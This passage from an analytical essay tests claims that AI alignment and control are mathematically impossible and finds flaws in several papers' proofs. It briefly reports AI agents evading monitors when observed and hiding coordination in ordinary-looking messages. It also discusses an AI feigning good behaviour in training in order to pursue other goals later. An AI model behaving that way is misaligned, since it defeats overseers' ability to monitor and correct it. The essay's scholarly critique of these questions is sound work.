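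The error matters because monitoring a program as it runs is one of the main ways around the theorem. Großmann has better evidence against relying on monitors, including a study in which monitors became less reliable when AI agents knew someone was observing them, and another in which agents hid their coordination in ordinary-looking messages.

### Bold titles and cautious text

Großmann's title is *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, and the abstract adds that alignment is not solvable even where people can specify it. In the body of the paper, however, Großmann grants that narrow alignment problems "may be solvable under restricted conditions", and gives restricting an agent to approved actions as an example of a goal that people can specify. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that even this goal could not be achieved.

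The "nor sufficient" part of the title rests on Großmann's argument that well-behaved systems can still do harm through their effects on society, not on an impossibility theorem. In one example, a program sends more police to an area, the police record more crime there, and the program responds by sending even more. The argument is a good reason not to rely on alignment alone, and it would apply even if alignment were easy.

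The claims in *On Controllability of AI* also vary in strength. Yampolskiy writes in one place that the control problem is not solvable, and in another that we don't know its status "with any degree of confidence". He introduces the proof with a narrower claim, that safety and control can't be achieved together "with 100% certainty".

Yampolskiy gets from a lack of certainty to an unsolvable problem by arguing that when human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is a judgement about which risks are acceptable, and a hard one to defend, because a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is far better than a one-in-ten chance. The same paper describes systems that trade some capability for some control and could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk".

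The word "impossible" adds to the confusion because it can mean two things. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says it can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or to the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky meant the feeling when he called friendly AI impossible, and wrote in the same essay that it was "not truly impossible". Yampolskiy quotes both remarks, but lists the first among statements by people who think AI is uncontrollable.

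### Four changes of meaning

Four mistaken inferences recur in these papers and reports:

- **From every program to this program:** no method judges all programs correctly, so nobody can judge the one in front of us.
- **From verifying to building:** nobody can test every system for safety, so nobody can build a safe one.
- **From certainty to any assurance:** nobody can be certain that an AI is safe, so nobody can have good reason to think so.
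- **From one method to all methods:** one way of controlling an AI fails, so every way fails.

The usual objection to applying Rice's theorem to a particular AI is that developers can choose a design that is easier to check. Yampolskiy replies that most of them won't. He estimates that perhaps 1% of researchers care about safety, because a leading machine learning conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop only 100. Even if those researchers are ten times as productive as the others, by his calculation they have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance that people will have to deal with an "arbitrary AI".

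Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build the first general AI, but the bigger problem is the word "arbitrary", because an AI from a careless company is still one particular program. It may be very hard to check, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is. The 91% would also fall if companies hired more safety researchers, which wouldn't affect whether a theorem is true.

In the same passage, Yampolskiy also misuses the term "non-trivial". He calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible", as if Rice's theorem applied more strongly to more important properties. In the theorem's sense, whether a program ever prints the letter A is just as non-trivial as whether it is safe.

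CSER complained in 2021 that many popular summaries of the containment paper confused verifying that an AI is safe with building a safe one. These summaries presented the paper as showing that complex AI can't be designed without unintended consequences. Yampolskiy goes further and argues that a solution to the control problem would imply that several established theorems are wrong. But if a company made an AI safe by restricting what it could do, the theorems of Rice, Gödel and Arrow would all still be true, because their premises wouldn't apply to that AI.

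Brcic and Yampolskiy are more careful about certainty. They found that some theorems "have implicit assumptions that limit application", and in their table they mark several entries as unproven and the proof that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous. They conclude that the limits of deduction and our incomplete knowledge of the physical world rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable".

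The first conclusion doesn't rule out proofs that particular programs meet written requirements, such as the proof for Signal's code. In the second conclusion, Brcic and Yampolskiy don't specify how high the probability should be.

The clearest example of extending a result from one method to all methods involves a paradoxical order. Yampolskiy imagines ordering an AI to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys. The paradox shows that no AI can follow every possible order literally. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider cites the same paradox but concludes that it makes "absolute containment theoretically impossible". That doesn't follow, because containing an AI doesn't require it to obey every order.

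Sometimes a later paper restores a condition that an earlier argument left out. The good regulator theorem in control theory shows that the simplest optimal controller of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy used it to argue that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model it. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem covers only optimal control, and that a controller can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without modelling the weather.

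### Opposite policies from the same claim

People who agree that full control is impossible can still disagree about what to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Großmann quotes, wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem. If no solution exists, development would have to stop for good. The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that a proof of impossibility could be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and a proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems.

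Some opponents of artificial general intelligence argue that nobody should ever build it. In one version of their argument, machines that repair and replace their own parts would evolve. Whatever goals the machines started with, selection would over time favour changes that keep them going, including changes that make the Earth unfit for people. This is a serious concern, but it is a prediction about evolution that depends on whether the machines could notice and correct such changes, which no theorem about computation settles.

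Haider draws a very different conclusion, that people should give up on complete control and manage the risk instead. Haider recommends putting money and computing power towards detecting and limiting harmful behaviour, with human supervision and monitoring while the AI runs. Haider keeps the remark about errors but changes "arbitrarily small" to "small". "Arbitrarily small" would mean that people could reduce the error rate as far as they like, which would be much better for risk management. Alfonseca and colleagues don't prove that this is possible for a superintelligence, so the weaker wording may be wiser.

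Großmann would invest in making institutions and societies more resilient rather than wait for a solution to alignment that may never come. CSER pointed out that if the popular summaries were right, funders ought to move money away from formal verification and AI safety research, because researchers in those fields would be attempting the impossible.

The theorems are compatible with all of these policies. They would be true whether the best safeguards left a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but most people would want very different policies in those two cases. To choose between stopping AI development and managing its risks, people need to estimate how much risk would remain and what they would lose by stopping.

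### Who promised a proof?

Defenders of these papers can reply that the theorems address people who want proof of safety, and some people do want it. Yampolskiy collects several definitions of the control problem. One requires that systems of any level of intelligence remain "strictly under human control", and another requires a formal solution that would guarantee safety before anyone deploys a powerful AI. Großmann defends worst-case analysis on the same grounds.

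Rice's theorem is a good reply to anyone who promises a single automatic test that will correctly certify every AI, and to any regulator who plans to rely on one.

The reply is less effective against supporters of guaranteed safe AI, whose opposing view Großmann discusses. They want proofs about particular systems, and theorems about all programs don't rule out such proofs. Großmann mainly objects that these proofs assume an accurate model of an open and changing world, which is a stronger criticism than undecidability.

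Many optimists promise much less than a proof. Yampolskiy criticises them for offering opinions without rigorous arguments, but Baumann, one of the people he quotes, claims only an 80 to 90% chance of successful alignment in a narrow sense. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thinks it feasible to solve the safety problem "well enough to move forward". A proof that certainty is unattainable does not refute either view.

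Yampolskiy also argues that optimists have the burden of proof. Nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved, and computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't known to be unsolvable before investing in it. When a mistake could kill everyone, it is reasonable to expect developers to show that a system is safe, rather than critics to show that it is dangerous. But this is an argument for caution when we don't know enough, and it doesn't depend on any impossibility theorem.

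## How can a reader test a new claim of impossibility?

New claims of impossibility keep appearing, and readers often come across one before any critic has examined it. They can do much of the checking themselves, in six steps:

1. Write out the theorem with its quantifiers, the words such as "every" and "some" that fix what it covers.
2. List the premises, including any that the proof uses without stating them.
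3. Drop each premise in turn and look for a witness, an example in which the others hold and the conclusion fails.
4. Ask whether each premise is true of systems that people build or could build.
5. Restate the conclusion at the strength the proof supports.
6. Apply the same argument to something people have already done. If it rules that out as well, it proves too much.

*The Alignment Trap: Complexity Barriers*, a paper from June 2025, is a good test case because it claims so much. According to its abstract, alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction", which the author calls the enumeration paradox. The author supports this with five proofs: that safe policies have measure zero, that checking a policy's safety is intractable, that the necessary training data can't exist, that safety rules contain more information than a network can store, and that training for capability works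 against safety. A policy here is a rule that gives an output for every input. A neural network's parameters determine its policy.

### Safe policies and measure zero

A set of parameter settings has measure zero if we can cover it with boxes whose total volume is as small as we like. For example, a line on a sheet of paper has no area, so a dart with an infinitely fine point has zero probability of landing on it.

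Even if safe policies have measure zero, that doesn't show that training can't find them. Any single parameter setting also has measure zero, so the probability of picking exactly that setting at random is zero, yet every training run ends at one. (Real computers store each parameter with limited precision, so the number of settings is finite and each can have a tiny positive probability.)

The theorem itself is also false. It covers networks built from ReLUs, the units that replace negative numbers with 0, and concerns policies that stay safe when the input changes slightly. Consider a network with one ReLU and two parameters, w and b. It receives a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs

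max(0, wx + b).

Suppose an output above 1 is harmful. If w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, the output is never more than 0.8, so the network is safe for every input. It would remain safe even if the input rose to 1.5. These settings fill a square with an area of 0.16, which is not zero.

The error is in the step where the proof changes the parameters. Each network is given a safety margin that varies continuously with its parameters, and the step is meant to show that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below the required level. But if the margin is 0.5 and the required level is 0.1, a small enough change lowers the margin only to about 0.49. Continuity therefore implies the opposite of the theorem. Any network whose margin is above the required level is surrounded by other safe networks, and together they have positive measure.

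The author's experiment also counts against the theorem. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) were within the tolerance, with a hazard probability of at most 0.01. If the set still had measure zero when some error is allowed, as the author claims, the sample would almost certainly have contained none. The author nevertheless presents the experiment as support for the measure-zero results.

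### Can training reach a thin set?

Some requirements do produce sets of measure zero. If the network above must output exactly 0.3 when x is 0.5, its parameters have to lie on a line. The author has a further theorem about such sets, which says that almost every training path misses the safe policies entirely. It has three premises:

- The safe set is thin, meaning that its dimension is less than n − 1, where n is the number of parameters.
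- Training starts from a random point with a smooth distribution.
- Almost every path that starts outside the safe set never enters it.

The third premise is almost the same as the conclusion, and the proof fails without it. Suppose there are two parameters and the only safe setting is (0, 0). If every training path heads straight for that point, slows down and stops there, the first two premises hold, but every path reaches the safe set.

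The author defends the third premise by arguing that a typical curve misses a set this thin, just as a random curve through a room usually misses a given thread. But developers train networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that reduces a measure of error fastest, so the parameters don't follow a random curve.

Networks regularly fit their training data almost perfectly, although the parameter settings that fit perfectly typically form a thin set. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proves that when a network with n parameters is trained on d data points, with n greater than d, these settings, if any exist, generally form a set of dimension n − d. With 1,000 parameters and 100 data points, that is a 900-dimensional set in a 1,000-dimensional space. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized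 Neural Networks* (2018) explains theoretically why gradient descent from a random start can still bring the training error to zero.

A defender could correctly answer that gradient descent may approach the set without ever landing on it. But the author assumes elsewhere that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in safety, so a network close enough to a perfectly safe one would be nearly safe.

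The more serious difficulty is that developers have no measure of error that reaches zero only for safe networks. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that when infinitely many settings fit the training data, it matters which of them training finds. Some may be safe and others not. Whether training favours the safe ones depends on the data, the network and the training method, so it can't be determined from the dimension of the safe set alone.

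Even when a set of models has positive measure, the chance of hitting it by random sampling is a poor guide to whether training can reach it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) examines Pythia 31M, a small language model that was produced by training. It estimates the chance that randomly chosen parameters would behave almost exactly like the trained model at one in 10^360,000,000.

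Volume may still matter. Scherlis and Belrose's results fit the hypothesis that, among networks that do equally well in training, gradient descent tends to find the kinds that take up more of the parameter space. If unsafe networks took up most of the space occupied by networks that do well in training, rather than most of the whole parameter space, this would be some evidence that training will produce an unsafe one.

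### Which tolerance makes checking hard?

The second proof is better. It is meant to show that deciding whether a policy is unsafe on at most a fraction ε of possible inputs is coNP-complete when ε is small enough. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, which here is a single harmful input. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and no fast method solves every case of one unless P equals NP.

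The proof turns logical formulas into policies. For a formula with m true-or-false variables, the policy takes m bits as input and behaves safely exactly when those bits make the formula true. For example, "x or y" is false only when both variables are false, so its policy is unsafe on one input in four. A policy built this way is safe on every input if and only if its formula is always true, and checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

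The paper assumes only that the class of policies is expressive, meaning that it can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on m inputs. The proof also needs policies that can express a formula without becoming enormously longer than it. Without this premise, each policy could be a complete table of inputs and outputs. Tables can express any pattern, but a checker only has to read down the table, which takes time in proportion to its length. Neural networks can express formulas compactly enough, so the missing premise is true of the systems that matter most.

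The tolerance ε is a bigger problem, because the proof works only if ε is below 2^−m. A formula that is not always true may be false for only one of the 2^m possible inputs, and a higher tolerance would allow that one failure.

The author writes that high-stakes uses such as aviation and medicine need a tolerance of around one in a billion, which is well inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The author gives this figure as an example of what such fields require and doesn't derive it from the theorem. The theorem doesn't support the claim about complex systems, because its proof needs a tolerance below 2^−m for an m-bit input, and 2^−m gets smaller as m grows. One in a billion is below 2^−m only when m is at most 29, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. For an 80-bit input, the proof needs a tolerance below about one in 10^24.

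A defender could repair the argument by requiring an exact answer, because deciding whether a large system's failure rate is just above or just below one in a billion is also hard. The answer can depend on a single input. But few people need that much precision, and three billion random tests without a failure are good evidence that the rate is below one in a billion, however complex the system is.

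The author also claims that checking becomes coNP-complete once m reaches ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. If n is the number of parameters, as elsewhere in the paper, a network with 1,000 parameters reaches this threshold at 11 bits, which allows only 2,048 different inputs, few enough to try them all easily. In general, the number of inputs at the threshold is at most four times the number of parameters, so checking is still quick there.

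Another theorem is meant to show that a hidden fault can survive any attempt to align a policy and still be extremely hard to detect. A secret key determines which inputs cause a catastrophe. The proof relies on the faults being hard to find, but the policy is catastrophic on about half of all inputs. A tester without the key who tried 20 random inputs would have only about one chance in a million of missing the problem. The fault would be much harder to detect if very few inputs caused a catastrophe.

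### A method that aligns every policy

The author also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. A technique here is any procedure that takes a policy and returns a modified one. This definition allows a technique that discards the policy and returns one that always gives the same harmless answer, and this technique aligns every policy.

The proof builds a policy that does the opposite of what each technique would do to a different policy. It does not show that the policy it builds is still unsafe after the techniques have changed it, which the theorem requires.

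Replacing every AI with a fixed answer is useless. The author could exclude such techniques by requiring them to preserve the policy's capability, as in the theorem about hidden faults. A reader would then have to test a different theorem. One possible counterexample to it is a filter that replaces only the harmful outputs, if someone can say which outputs are harmful.

### Learning without a list of rules

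The enumeration paradox is the logical contradiction in the abstract. We use machine learning because we can't list every safety rule, but making it safe requires examples that only a complete list could provide.

This argument has two premises that are easy to mistake for one. It assumes that a system must see examples of every case, and that people need a list of rules to produce those examples.

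Addition is a counterexample to the first. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, counting numbers with leading zeros. The network trained on 992 of them and learned to solve problems outside that set, though not perfectly.

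Addition doesn't test the second premise, because people know a complete rule for it, but image recognition does. Most people can label a photograph of a cat correctly, but nobody has written a complete set of rules for telling cats from everything else. Networks learn the task from the labels. Similarly, a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that chatbots follow instructions in other languages after developers have taught them to follow instructions in English.

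So there is no logical contradiction, but there is still a practical problem. The same commenter describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an AI was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the AI learned to go right, and it kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. The developers didn't need to list every possible position, but someone had to notice that the position mattered. With a powerful AI, people might notice the missing variation only after a disaster.

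In the third proof, the author argues that training for safety needs abundant examples of rare disasters, and that this is a contradiction. But training can include many examples of an event that rarely happens in the world. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators far more often than they experience them in the air. However, a simulated disaster may leave out whatever makes the real one dangerous.

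The claim about information has a similar gap, because even if the rules of safety contain more arbitrary detail than a network can store, the network may not have to store them. A pharmacist looks up drug interactions instead of memorising them all, and an AI can consult a database or ask a person. Researchers could test the fifth claim, that changes that make an AI more capable generally make it less safe, by measurement. It isn't true of every change, since a self-driving car that gets better at recognising pedestrians becomes both more capable and safer.

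### When an argument proves too much

The author also argues from rarity by counting policies rather than measuring volumes. There are 2^(2^m) possible policies that give a yes-or-no answer to every m-bit input. If only one is perfectly safe, its share is 1 in 2^(2^m), or about 1 in 10^308 for m = 10.

The paper's definition of expressiveness doesn't support this number. It concerns m separate *inputs*, and there are only 2^m ways to answer m yes-or-no questions. For m = 10, a single safe policy would then be one of 1,024. The premise that only one policy is safe is also doubtful, because most questions have more than one harmless answer.

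Even with the larger number, the argument would rule out things that neural networks can learn. Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to addition. The network's 992 training problems leave open more than 10^430,000,000 ways of answering the rest, and nearly all of them are wrong almost everywhere. By this reasoning, the network should have had no chance of learning to add.

Networks can represent bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data but no better than chance on new data. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of good ones, yet ordinary training still found a network that was right on 98.5% of the new data.

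The flaw is the assumption that every policy is equally likely. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which shows that "random" has no definite meaning until someone describes how the choice is made. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

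The post's author adds a biological example in the comments. Of all possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce legs. Legs are common anyway, because evolution doesn't pick sequences at random.

One commenter on the post defends counting arguments, arguing that friendly goals will take up only a small part of almost any reasonable space of goals. On this view, counting gives a starting estimate, which should then be adjusted using what is known about training. The post's author agrees that counting provides some evidence, but gives a counting argument less weight the further it is from how developers train AI.

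A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay raises a stronger objection, similar to the reply Arvan could make. An AI with almost any goal might give the right answers in training if it understood that doing so would help it pursue that goal later. The addition example shows that being rare doesn't make something unreachable, but it doesn't answer this objection.

### What survives

The verification result is correct at zero tolerance if the policies are networks that can represent formulas compactly. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can decide for every such network whether it is perfectly safe. Katz and colleagues had already proved a similar result about ReLU networks in 2017. The author also proves that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all but fails on another input, provided there are more inputs than tests and the policy class can express such a policy.

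The author anticipates the objection that worst-case results can be misleading. Quicksort, a common sorting method, is slow in the worst case but fast on average. The author replies that advanced AI is different because a system with the wrong goals would look for the rare cases in which safeguards fail, might behave well until testing ended, and could cause an irreversible disaster.

These are good reasons to want a tolerance of zero, because the share of harmful inputs is a poor measure of risk if something is looking for them. But, like Großmann's defence of worst-case analysis, they concern the worst *input*, while the hardness result concerns the worst *network*.

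The paper's claims also became stronger between versions. An earlier text describes two barriers, the difficulty of checking safety and of defining it, and states that this is "not a declaration of impossibility". The abstract of the second version claims a logical contradiction and five proofs. The earlier text ends with three options: limit what AI systems can do so that people can check them, accept risks that people can only estimate, or build systems that are safe by construction. If safety were logically contradictory, the first and third options would make no sense.

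According to the abstract, a formal verification of the main theorems in Lean is in progress. A Lean proof would show that the conclusions follow from the stated premises, so trying to write one should expose the mistake about small changes in the safety margin. But Lean would accept the theorem about training paths, because its conclusion follows from its three premises. People still have to judge whether those premises are true of AI.

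### What the procedure cannot settle

Refuting a proof doesn't show that its conclusion is false. The network with one ReLU is safe, but that isn't evidence that anyone can build a safe AI that writes software or runs a company. Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay agrees that counting arguments are a bad way to reason about neural networks, but adds that this "does not mean that alignment is easy".

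The procedure can also miss things. A reader who finds no witness may not have looked hard enough, and a tacit premise is easy to overlook if it seems obvious. The "proves too much" test shows that an argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is, and the argument may be repairable. If a repair adds a premise, the reader has to start again with the new theorem.

Even a good witness may describe a system that nobody wants to pay for. Developers could keep inputs short enough to test them all, but most uses of AI need longer ones. They could also choose networks that are easy to check, but these may be less capable or cost more to train.
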